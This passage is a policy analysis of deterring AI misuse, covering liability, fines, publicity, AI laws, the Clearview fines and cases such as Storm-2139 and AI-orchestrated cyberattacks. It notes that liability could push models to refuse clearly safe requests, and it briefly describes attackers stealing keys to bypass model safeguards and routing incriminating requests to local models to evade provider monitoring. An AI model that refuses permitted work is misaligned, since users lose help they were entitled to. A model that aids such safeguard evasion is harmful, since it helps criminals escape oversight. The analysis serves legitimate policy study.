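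For offenders abroad, the most useful of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone else who has assets and can control what the offender does. Employers, for example, are often liable for harm their employees cause. A company that hosts an AI model has assets, but much less control over its users than an employer has over its staff.

### When gatekeeper liability works

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Kraakman developed the theory of this kind of liability, which can also apply to accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman sets out four conditions for such liability to succeed, and the table applies them to a company that hosts an AI model.

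| Condition | Does a model host meet it? |
|---|---|
| Practicable penalties don't deter the offenders themselves | Yes for offenders in safe havens, less clearly for those at home |
| The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act | Partly, because misuse damages its reputation but monitoring costs money |
| The gatekeeper can stop the misconduct whatever offenders want and whatever alternatives they have | Often not, if offenders can run an open-weight model instead |
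| The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost | Sometimes, depending on how easily it can tell lawful requests from harmful ones |

The third condition is the most difficult one for AI. An accountant can block a fraud because the client needs an accountant's signature, but a model host can block a fraudster only if other models are worse, more expensive or harder to use.

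Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if it deters corporate wrongdoing more cheaply than direct penalties for the company and the individuals responsible, which is hard to show. If the wrongdoer is in a safe haven, direct penalties achieve very little, so gatekeeper liability is easier to justify, though the burden on lawful users still counts against it.

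### Fines at paper mills

One of the best studies of how companies respond to penalties, Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), examined water pollution from 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so violations appear in the records even when no inspector visited. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for exceeding the limits on two common pollutants.

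Shimshack and Ward used recent fines, inspections and warnings in a state to predict whether each mill there would break its limits in a given month. They adjusted for differences between mills and for inspectors' tendency to visit the worst ones. In the year after a fine, statewide violations were about two-thirds lower than the model predicts without the fine. In the second year, they were roughly 27 percent lower.

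After the regulator fined one mill, mills it had not fined improved almost as much. Their managers apparently saw the fine as evidence that the regulator was willing to act. Studies that cover only the fined company would miss most of the fine's effect.

Larger fines worked only slightly better than smaller ones. A 10 percent increase in a fine was associated with about 1 percent fewer violations. The 44 formal orders and notices that regulators issued without a fine had no detectable effect.

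These results suggest that companies care more about whether the regulator punishes anyone than about the exact size of the penalty. However, the wider evidence on whether certainty or severity deters companies more is unsettled. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, notes that field studies of crime tend to find a larger effect for certainty, but laboratory experiments have found the opposite. It adds that earlier studies of regulation, including Shimshack and Ward's, never formally compared the two.

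The estimate also rests on few fines, imposed by only eight of the 23 regulators. A state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways, such as refusing to renew permits, so the estimate could overstate the effect of the fines. The mills' reports might also be dishonest, though Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present.

If AI companies behave like paper mills, fining one model provider for ignoring obvious misuse could make other providers more careful, while a formal warning might have no effect. But every mill had a permit and a fixed address in the regulator's territory, so the result is weak evidence about companies that could leave that territory or never operated from it.

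### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publicity can also change how companies behave. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about companies whose penalties for safety violations met a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold as a natural experiment. A company fined $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger penalty. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry near companies just above and just below the threshold. Since the penalties were almost the same, any difference should come from the publicity.

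The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that after a press release from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, while an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. The effect of a press release weakens with distance. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, similar workplaces within 50 kilometres improved on average 75 percent as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them.

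Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The estimate depends on the method, and Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* put it at at least 40. Even if the number were 40, a press release would be a very cheap way to improve safety.

Publicity improved workplaces in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones, according to the American Economic Association. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity strengthens workers' position when they demand safer conditions, so employers improve safety to avoid a costly dispute. This could also explain why the paper mills ignored formal notices, which may never have reached anyone who could pressure them.

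Companies have more trouble dismissing criticism from their own workers or customers than governments have dismissing a rival's accusations as hostile. An AI developer whose model helped criminals might worry that publicity would drive away business clients, or researchers who could easily find other jobs. The anonymous owner of an offshore website that sells fake nude pictures has no such clients or staff to lose, and publicity might even bring in customers.

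### Malpractice and defective products

Regulators impose fines and issue press releases, but liability usually depends on victims going to court. The evidence that liability makes people more careful is weaker than the evidence for fines and press releases.

Doctors are the most studied group. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability, most of which compared places or periods with stricter and looser rules. Of the 20 studies that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk, and the other five found only limited evidence of one.

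Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients at American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over their treatment but family members could. The hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have led doctors to order extra care that did little good.

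Other results are more favourable to liability. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patient safety declined in states that capped malpractice damages, compared with states that did not.

Liability often has little effect on doctors, perhaps because the certainty of a penalty is low. A large study of hospital records in New York found that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Insurance pays most successful claims, and premiums often depend more on a doctor's specialty than on past mistakes.

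Limiting manufacturers' liability can reduce accidents when users also influence safety. A 1994 American law ended most claims against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes became less likely to crash after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

That result doesn't apply to a fraud victim, who has no control over the model. It could apply to a business that builds a product on someone else's model, because the business would have less reason to monitor its own users if the developer always had to pay for misuse.

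### What AI companies are liable for now

American and European law generally does not hold an AI developer responsible for every crime its users commit. It imposes narrower duties, and regulators rather than victims enforce many of them.

American states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Many address problems other than misuse, such as bias in hiring. Laws on misuse often target the user. Nearly all states prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's election deepfake laws because those laws could also suppress parody and satire.

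The table lists some of the main laws that put duties on companies.

| Law | Duty related to misuse | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, when a victim asks | Covers platforms that carry the images, not every company whose model can make them |
| California's frontier AI law | The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Concerns catastrophic risks and gives victims no right to damages |
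| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, due to begin in January 2027 | Also concerns catastrophic risks |
| Texas's AI governance law | Bans AI systems intended to encourage crime or produce child sexual abuse imagery | Requires intent, which the developer of a general-purpose model rarely has |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | Fines go to public authorities, not victims |
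| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software, including AI, must compensate people for injury and damage to property | Does not cover purely financial losses, such as money lost to fraud |

The EU directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A crime by someone else does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. This gives courts a defendant inside the EU, but only if the product has an importer or representative there. Models that hobbyists release for free are exempt.

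The EU also considered an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but never adopted it. Tran sees the two proposals as recognition that people harmed by AI often can't get the evidence they need.

In the United States, a victim can sue an AI company for negligence under ordinary state law. The victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Claims that a company assisted a crime are harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to keep the group off its service.

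The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a federal right to sue developers over defective AI systems. It would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. That would remove one obstacle to suing a foreign company, but a victim who won would still have to find assets to collect.

### Should developers pay for misuse?

Supporters of developer liability argue that the developer can often prevent misuse at lower cost than anyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $2 million monitoring system would prevent $10 million of the harm that criminals cause with a model each year. Without liability, the developer would gain only a better reputation from the system. If courts made the developer pay for 30 percent of the harm, the system would save the developer $3 million, which is more than it costs.

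How much a developer can expect to pay for misuse of its model depends on how often victims can prove which model the criminal used. If they succeed in only 10 percent of cases, a system that prevents $10 million in harm saves the developer $1 million, and isn't worth buying if it costs more than that. Proof can be hard to find, since a recording of a cloned voice may contain nothing that identifies the model that made it. Liability should therefore work best where it is most certain, such as when a provider's own records show that it ignored repeated warnings about an account.

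Courts could make up for low certainty by awarding three times the harm, which would raise the saving in the second case back to $3 million. Severity can replace certainty here because courts can reach a large company's money, unlike that of a fraudster in a safe haven. The judgment-proof problem returns if the damages exceed the company's assets, as they easily could for a start-up.

American courts can hold a careless party liable for someone else's deliberate crime when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries may be liable for the next one. Critics object that the criminal, not the developer, caused the harm, and a deliberate crime can break the legal chain of causation. But by analogy with the landlord, a provider that knows an account is sending fraudulent messages and leaves it open has a weak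 argument that only the criminal is responsible.

It is much harder to blame a developer just because some of its millions of users will predictably commit crimes. Lawmakers sometimes decide that such companies should not pay, as the US Congress did in 2005 when it protected gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal use of their products. Evidence on deterrence can't settle whether to grant such protection, because the choice is partly about fairness.

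**Lawful users.** Liability may also make AI developers refuse too many lawful requests. A security researcher and an intruder can ask nearly the same question about a software flaw. If the researcher finds the flaw first, everyone who uses the software benefits, but the AI developer earns only the price of a subscription. If the intruder succeeded, the developer would have to pay damages, so refusing both requests is safer for the developer. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that unclear liability rules could make models overly cautious, and cite tests in which models refused clearly safe requests that mentioned sensitive topics. Military doctors responded to liability in a similar way, giving extra care to patients who could sue.

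A clear negligence standard would reduce this problem, because a developer that took the required precautions would gain nothing by refusing more. Regulators could specify the precautions, such as checking the identity of customers who want riskier functions. But the standard would have to change as models improve, and a vague standard would bring back much of the caution.

The objection that matters most for offenders abroad is displacement, meaning that they will switch to foreign or open-weight models. The legal position of open-weight developers is also uncertain. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company that deployed it is the clearer target, and the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

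Not everyone will switch. Few booter customers moved to Bitcoin when they could no longer pay through PayPal. Many people who use open-weight models rely on hosting companies that courts can reach, so liability could prevent a good deal of casual misuse. It would do much less to stop professionals who can run a model themselves.

### Offshore AI companies

Companies can also move abroad. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicts that strict regulation will create havens for AI companies like those for hidden money. In Nussbaum's example, a firm wants to produce election misinformation that its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda uses a data centre in Brazil to run a model licensed from Ireland, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. An investigator would need help from several governments, and each company might be acting legally where it is based.

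Nussbaum compares this to shipping, where many owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety and working conditions. Avoiding rules this way should be easier with software, since ships are large and easy to track.

A ship registered in Panama still has to enter ports in stricter countries, where inspectors can detain it. An offshore AI service may likewise need computing power, payment companies and customers in countries that enforce the law, which would make it vulnerable there. Nussbaum expects governments to rely on large technology companies to check their clients, as they rely on banks to detect money laundering, but warns that efforts against money laundering have not been very successful.

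Large developers have more reason to cooperate. When Italy's privacy regulator challenged ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI temporarily withdrew it from the country, then restored it after making changes. OpenAI wanted Italian customers, and Italy could deny it access to them. A company with no customers in Italy does not have that incentive.

### Fining Clearview AI

The case of Clearview AI, an American company, shows how hard it can be to punish a foreign company, even one with a known address in a friendly country. Clearview collects pictures of faces from the internet and sells a service for searching them, mostly to police. European regulators object to the company's own data collection, not to criminals misusing an AI model, but the case tests the same enforcement powers.

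In May 2022 Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the regulator also issued an enforcement notice over the collection of British residents' images. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines in the four EU countries total about €96 million.

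Clearview appears not to have paid any of the fines. It argued that EU law didn't apply because it had no offices or customers in the EU. The regulators can't easily collect the money in the United States, since American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines.

Clearview challenged the British fine, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal largely reversed this ruling. According to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026), the judges confirmed the ICO's power to act but sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand.

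Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal scheduled three days of argument for October 2026. Rijo (2026) describes the dispute in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. British privacy law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and says its work is not closely enough connected to monitoring by its clients. It also argues that services for foreign governments fall outside the law. The campaign group Privacy International replied that only governments can claim this protection, not the private companies they hire.

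More than four years after the fine, the parties were still arguing about whether the ICO could impose it. A ruling for the ICO would help regulators establish jurisdiction over other foreign AI companies, but it would not give them a way to collect fines from those companies.

American victims were better placed to reach Clearview, but they faced the judgment-proof problem because the company could not afford a large cash settlement of their privacy claims. In 2025 a court instead approved a deal that gave them a 23 percent stake in Clearview, worth about $50 million. A federal appeals court has since cancelled the deal. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges called the benefits for people in the nationwide group "meager" by comparison, and said that someone representing that group should have agreed to the deal first.

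European authorities can still punish local customers, as Sweden did in 2021 when it fined its police for using Clearview. This can close a market to the company, but it doesn't stop the company from collecting Europeans' pictures.

Orders to delete data may worry Clearview more than fines. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that such an order could end its business. The database is Clearview's product, so losing it could cost the company far more than the £7.5 million fine. But Clearview holds the database, so a British regulator would need the company's cooperation or help from American authorities to make sure the pictures were deleted.

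In 2024 the Dutch regulator said it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. An executive who wants to visit Europe may take a personal penalty more seriously than a fine the company can ignore. Like indictments of foreign hackers, this approach depends on the suspect wanting to travel.

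## The record of enforcement against AI misuse

The public record of enforcement against AI misuse is short. It consists of some arrests, a few lawsuits and website seizures, and a growing number of reports from AI companies about misuse they found on their own services.

### Three arrests in Europe

The alleged $129 million impersonation fraud is the clearest case of police arresting suspects abroad. Police in Spain arrested the first suspect on 17 June 2026 and the second on 5 August, and British police arrested the third on 7 September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors in New York unsealed the indictment on 5 November. The extradition requests are still pending.

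The fraud allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). If those dates are right, the first arrest came almost two years after the fraud began and four months after it ended, so the arrests did not stop it.

Secrecy may have helped the police. The second suspect is from Israel, but he was in Spain seven weeks after police there arrested the first. If prosecutors had publicly named all three in June, he might have stayed away.

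A federal court in Manhattan had already convicted this man of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008. According to court documents cited by Greig, he also boasted of laundering $400 million since 1994. If the boast is true, he had spent three decades laundering money with one known American conviction. Mears and Stafford's point about people who learn from escaping punishment seems to apply to him.

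ABC News lists six victims' losses, totaling about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The FBI has asked other companies to come forward, so investigators may suspect that some victims never reported the crime. Neither ABC News nor Greig reports that an AI company noticed the fraud, or identifies the model the men used. The money went through bank accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China before the men allegedly converted it to cryptocurrency. Banks still had the best chance to stop a payment, even though AI made the callers more convincing.

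### A network that sold stolen access

Microsoft has used civil lawsuits to fight AI misuse. Its main case concerns Storm-2139, the company's name for a network that allegedly stole paying customers' access keys to AI services, bypassed the safeguards, and resold the access. Users made thousands of prohibited images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024, according to the security news site teiss, and sued in Virginia that December without knowing who the offenders were. American courts let plaintiffs sue unknown people as "John Does" and then use the court's powers to identify them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the court also let it seize a website the network depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong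 and Vietnam.

Since none of the four seems to live in the United States, Microsoft had to explain why an American court could hear the case. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that the network relied on computers in Virginia. Two of its web addresses ended in .org and .net, and the organisations that run those endings are based in Virginia. American courts therefore have power over much of the internet's infrastructure, even when the people using it are out of their reach. An offender can avoid this by choosing a web address and a host in another country, as booter operators seem to have done after the first seizures.

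Microsoft says the seizure and the lawsuit had a powerful deterrent effect on the network's members. It cites what they wrote after the court unsealed the case in January 2025. Members speculated about who the John Does were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs. These messages suggest members were worried and no longer trusted one another, much like LockBit's affiliates, but they don't show that anybody stopped.

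Ordinary users faced less legal risk. One of the emails claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft's amended complaint covers seven users, whose real names Microsoft did not yet know, and three of the seven do not appear to have made any prohibited images. If the email was accurate, about one user in 500 faced a lawsuit.

Microsoft could test its claim about deterrence by publishing how often people used stolen keys before and after the seizure. Even those figures would miss any displacement to other companies' AI services, for which the network also had tools and stolen keys. Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the lawsuit a positive move but was not sure it would matter in the end.

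It does not seem to have led to any arrests so far. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, reports only the seizure of the network's web addresses. The list mentions arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have added any it knew about in this case.

### Suspects close to home

Courts in Britain and elsewhere have jailed people for making child sexual abuse images with AI. Some of the suspects in the Storm-2139 case also live where police could easily arrest them. Microsoft identified one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect for the same reason, but kept the right to sue again. It also said it was preparing to refer cases to police in the United States and abroad.

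Microsoft thus named people whom American police would struggle to arrest and withheld the names of two Americans they could arrest easily. Withholding those names makes sense, because a suspect who learns of an investigation may destroy evidence. But it distorts the public record. Outsiders can identify people in Iran and Vietnam who may never face a court, but can't tell whether the two Americans faced any punishment.

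The case of the suspect in Britain suggests that borders may not be the main obstacle to enforcement. British police can arrest a resident without asking another government, but more than a year after Microsoft published the suspect's name, its list shows no arrest. The police may be investigating quietly, lack evidence, or have more urgent cases. The certainty of punishment for domestic offenders depends largely on what the police choose to investigate.

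### Arrests by other governments

A foreign government can also prosecute offenders itself. RaccoonO365 sold kits for imitating Microsoft's login pages and later added an AI product to help customers reach more victims. From July 2024, criminals used its kits to steal at least 5,000 sets of login details in 94 countries. A New York court allowed Microsoft to seize 338 of RaccoonO365's web addresses in September 2025, and investigators made arrests in Nigeria that December.

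A similar case, which Microsoft does not classify as AI abuse, went further. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced members of a group that sold login-stealing kits to two to three years in prison, with no extradition needed. Microsoft had seized the group's web addresses 15 months earlier.

In January 2026, Microsoft and police from several countries took down RedVDS, which rented cheap, disposable computers to fraudsters. Its customers used generative AI to pick targets and impersonate others, and the service contributed to about $70 million of reported losses in the United States in less than a year. Microsoft lists no arrests in that case. For both RedVDS and RaccoonO365, AI was an addition to an ordinary fraud business, and investigators used the same methods as they had against booters and ransomware gangs.

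### How long enforcement took

Three of these cases began or came to light in July 2024, which makes it easier to compare how quickly companies and police acted.

| Case | What happened in July 2024 | First public action | First known arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft discovered the abuse | Lawsuit unsealed after 6 months | None listed by June 2026 |
| RaccoonO365 | Earliest known thefts | Web addresses seized after 14 months | After 17 months |
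| Impersonation fraud | Alleged start of the scheme | Indictment unsealed after 28 months | After 23 months |

The dates are not perfectly comparable, because Microsoft's case is timed from discovery and the other two from the earliest known offences. Still, Microsoft was in court within months, while the arrests took between one and two years. A civil suit needs less proof than a criminal charge, and seizing a website doesn't require finding its owner.

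Delays in enforcement add to victims' losses even if the speed of punishment has no effect on deterrence. The impersonation fraud allegedly cost victims $129 million over 20 months, or about $6.5 million a month, so stopping it six months sooner would have saved them roughly $39 million.

### State hackers in AI companies' reports

AI companies have also accused states of misusing AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding model against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work.

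Anthropic published its findings two months after it detected the operation, far sooner than American prosecutors usually charge state hackers. A company can work quickly when it has records of an attacker's requests and doesn't have to persuade a grand jury. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attribution, but outsiders can't easily check it because it rests on the company's private records.

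The report also identifies the group only by a code name, GTG-1002, which doesn't restrict anyone's travel or embarrass any particular officer. An indictment would at least give border police a name to look for.

A company can close the attackers' accounts and warn their victims, but only a government can bring charges or restrict trade. Neither Anthropic's summary nor SecureWorld's account describes a government response, so they provide no evidence that the accusation had any consequences for China beyond the lost access and some bad publicity.

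It is also hard to tell whether the attackers changed their behaviour. The malware catalogue Malpedia links Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 to 37 group codes, and GTG-1002 is not among them. The group might have stopped, moved to another model or avoided detection. It might also have a new number, since the later codes have five digits instead of four.

In November 2026, Google reported that another group linked to China was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Anthropic's accusation therefore did not end such work, though there might have been more of it without the accusation.

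Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, predicted that countries would struggle to agree on global rules for national security AI, and that small groups of allies would instead respond to their rivals' misuse with sanctions, prosecutions, espionage and covert action. In the cases that Anthropic and Google described, companies made the accusations. Governments may have responded covertly, but a secret response can deter only attackers who notice it.

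### Attackers who run their own models

The same Google report describes what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from beginning to end without human direction. The system examined newly released software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that had not yet installed the updates.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed. The researchers might not have found it if the operators had secured the server. The server also held data stolen from victims and signs of an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many attacks had succeeded.

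The system combined leading AI models with models that ran on the operators' own machines, where no provider could see the requests. An attacker who uses both can send the hosted model only requests that look like ordinary programming and send the incriminating ones to the local model.

Without a provider's records, investigators have to attribute an attack using other clues. Google concluded from comments in the operators' code that they spoke Russian, but did not name a group or a state. Russian speakers live in many countries, including some that would extradite a hacker, and an attacker can write comments in another language to mislead investigators.

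Otto reports that the automated tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, so victims may notice more of the attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that this raises the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9, while the lack of provider records lowers the chance of attribution from 0.6 to 0.2. For the offender at home in the earlier example, the chance of conviction would fall from about 22 percent to about 13 percent (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8). Open-weight models can therefore weaken deterrence even when victims notice more attacks.

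Denial doesn't depend on identifying the attacker. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers are mostly still exploiting known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. An organisation that installs updates promptly is protected against those attacks.

### What closing an account does

Closing an account is the easiest sanction for an AI company to impose. It requires no court or arrest, and it works as well against someone in Russia as against someone in Ohio. Once the company notices the misuse, closure is quick and nearly certain. But it is very mild, because an offender who can open another account loses only a little time and money.

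The effect on a persistent offender depends on how long each account lasts and how long it takes to replace. If an account lasts L days and a replacement takes R days, the offender has access for L / (L + R) of the time. The table shows invented examples.

| | Replacement takes 1 day | Replacement takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Account lasts 10 days | 91% | 67% |
| Account lasts 1 day | 50% | 17% |

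Finding misuse faster therefore helps much more when accounts are hard to replace. This effect is denial rather than deterrence.

Criminals can buy new accounts to replace those that are closed. According to Microsoft's list, a group in Vietnam called Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them along with tools for defeating identity checks. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent, but doesn't say how long the drop lasted. This is one of the few measured effects in the company's list, and it came from disrupting the supply of accounts instead of closing them one at a time.

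Stricter identity checks would make new accounts harder to get, but they wouldn't stop someone from stealing an existing one. According to Microsoft's complaint in the Storm-2139 case, customers of the AI service had to give accurate names and contact details and meet eligibility criteria. The network got in using keys stolen from customers who had already done so. Closing a stolen account interrupts the thief but also cuts off the legitimate customer.

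Hosted models are not always fully monitored either. Microsoft lets some approved customers apply to change its abuse monitoring, for instance because they handle confidential data that they don't want Microsoft to review. Such exceptions can be made for good reasons, but they leave gaps in detection.

Offenders can also switch providers. If AI companies shared lists of banned users, a ban would be more severe and harder to escape, but a mistaken ban would also do more damage. If 100 of a service's million users were criminals, and its detection system flagged 90 percent of them and 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 90 criminals and about 1,000 innocent people. A company can correct a mistaken ban on its own service fairly easily, but an innocent person on a shared list could lose access to most of the leading models at once. Companies would need to review cases carefully and offer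 appeals before sharing names, which would sacrifice some of the speed that makes bans useful.

Even a perfect shared list would do nothing about someone running an open-weight model at home.

### Proposals for a national AI deterrence strategy

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Participants rated a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important priority they considered.

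The proposed strategy targets states that steal or sabotage important AI systems, not people who misuse AI to harm others. The two problems overlap because a government that stole a leading model's parameters could run the model without the developer's monitoring or any risk of losing an account. Deterring theft would therefore help preserve whatever detection hosted models provide.

A strategy against theft would also have some advantages over one against fraud. Theft has few targets, and few states can steal from them, so a government could state in advance which acts it would punish and how. But Goldsmith and Williams's objection to accusing without punishing would still apply.

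Participants may have been thinking mainly of importance rather than of what is likely to work, since the deterrence strategy is not among the six priorities they rated most cost-effective. Sharing information about incidents, by contrast, ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, although a government deterrence strategy is not an obvious source of business for them.

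### Offenders caught and offences deterred

All of these cases involve people who were caught or at least noticed, so they don't show how many others were deterred or how much misuse there was in total.

A rising number of reports may therefore reflect more misuse or better detection. If a company detects 10 percent of 1,000 offenders one year and 20 percent of 1,000 the next, its count doubles even though misuse hasn't changed. If stricter enforcement then drives half of the offenders to open-weight models, the count falls by half, and the company can't tell from its figures whether those offenders were deterred or moved elsewhere.

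Counts of attacks avoid some of these problems but have others. Google counted 22 previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase suggests that enforcement is not keeping up, but the count includes attacks made without AI, and better detection may explain part of the rise. The number of attempts can also be a poor measure of harm. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work.

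Companies could estimate how many offenders they miss by comparing their lists, as biologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose one company identifies 100 groups, another identifies 80, and 20 groups are on both lists. The first company has found a quarter of the second company's groups, so it may have found about a quarter of all groups, which would make the total around 400.

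The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. If many groups use only one company's models, the estimate will be too high, and if both companies tend to catch the same careless groups, it will be too low. The companies would also have to determine whether two code names refer to the same group. Comparing estimates from before and after a major arrest or sanction would give better evidence of deterrence than any single company's count, but the estimates would still leave out everyone who uses only open-weight models on their own machines.
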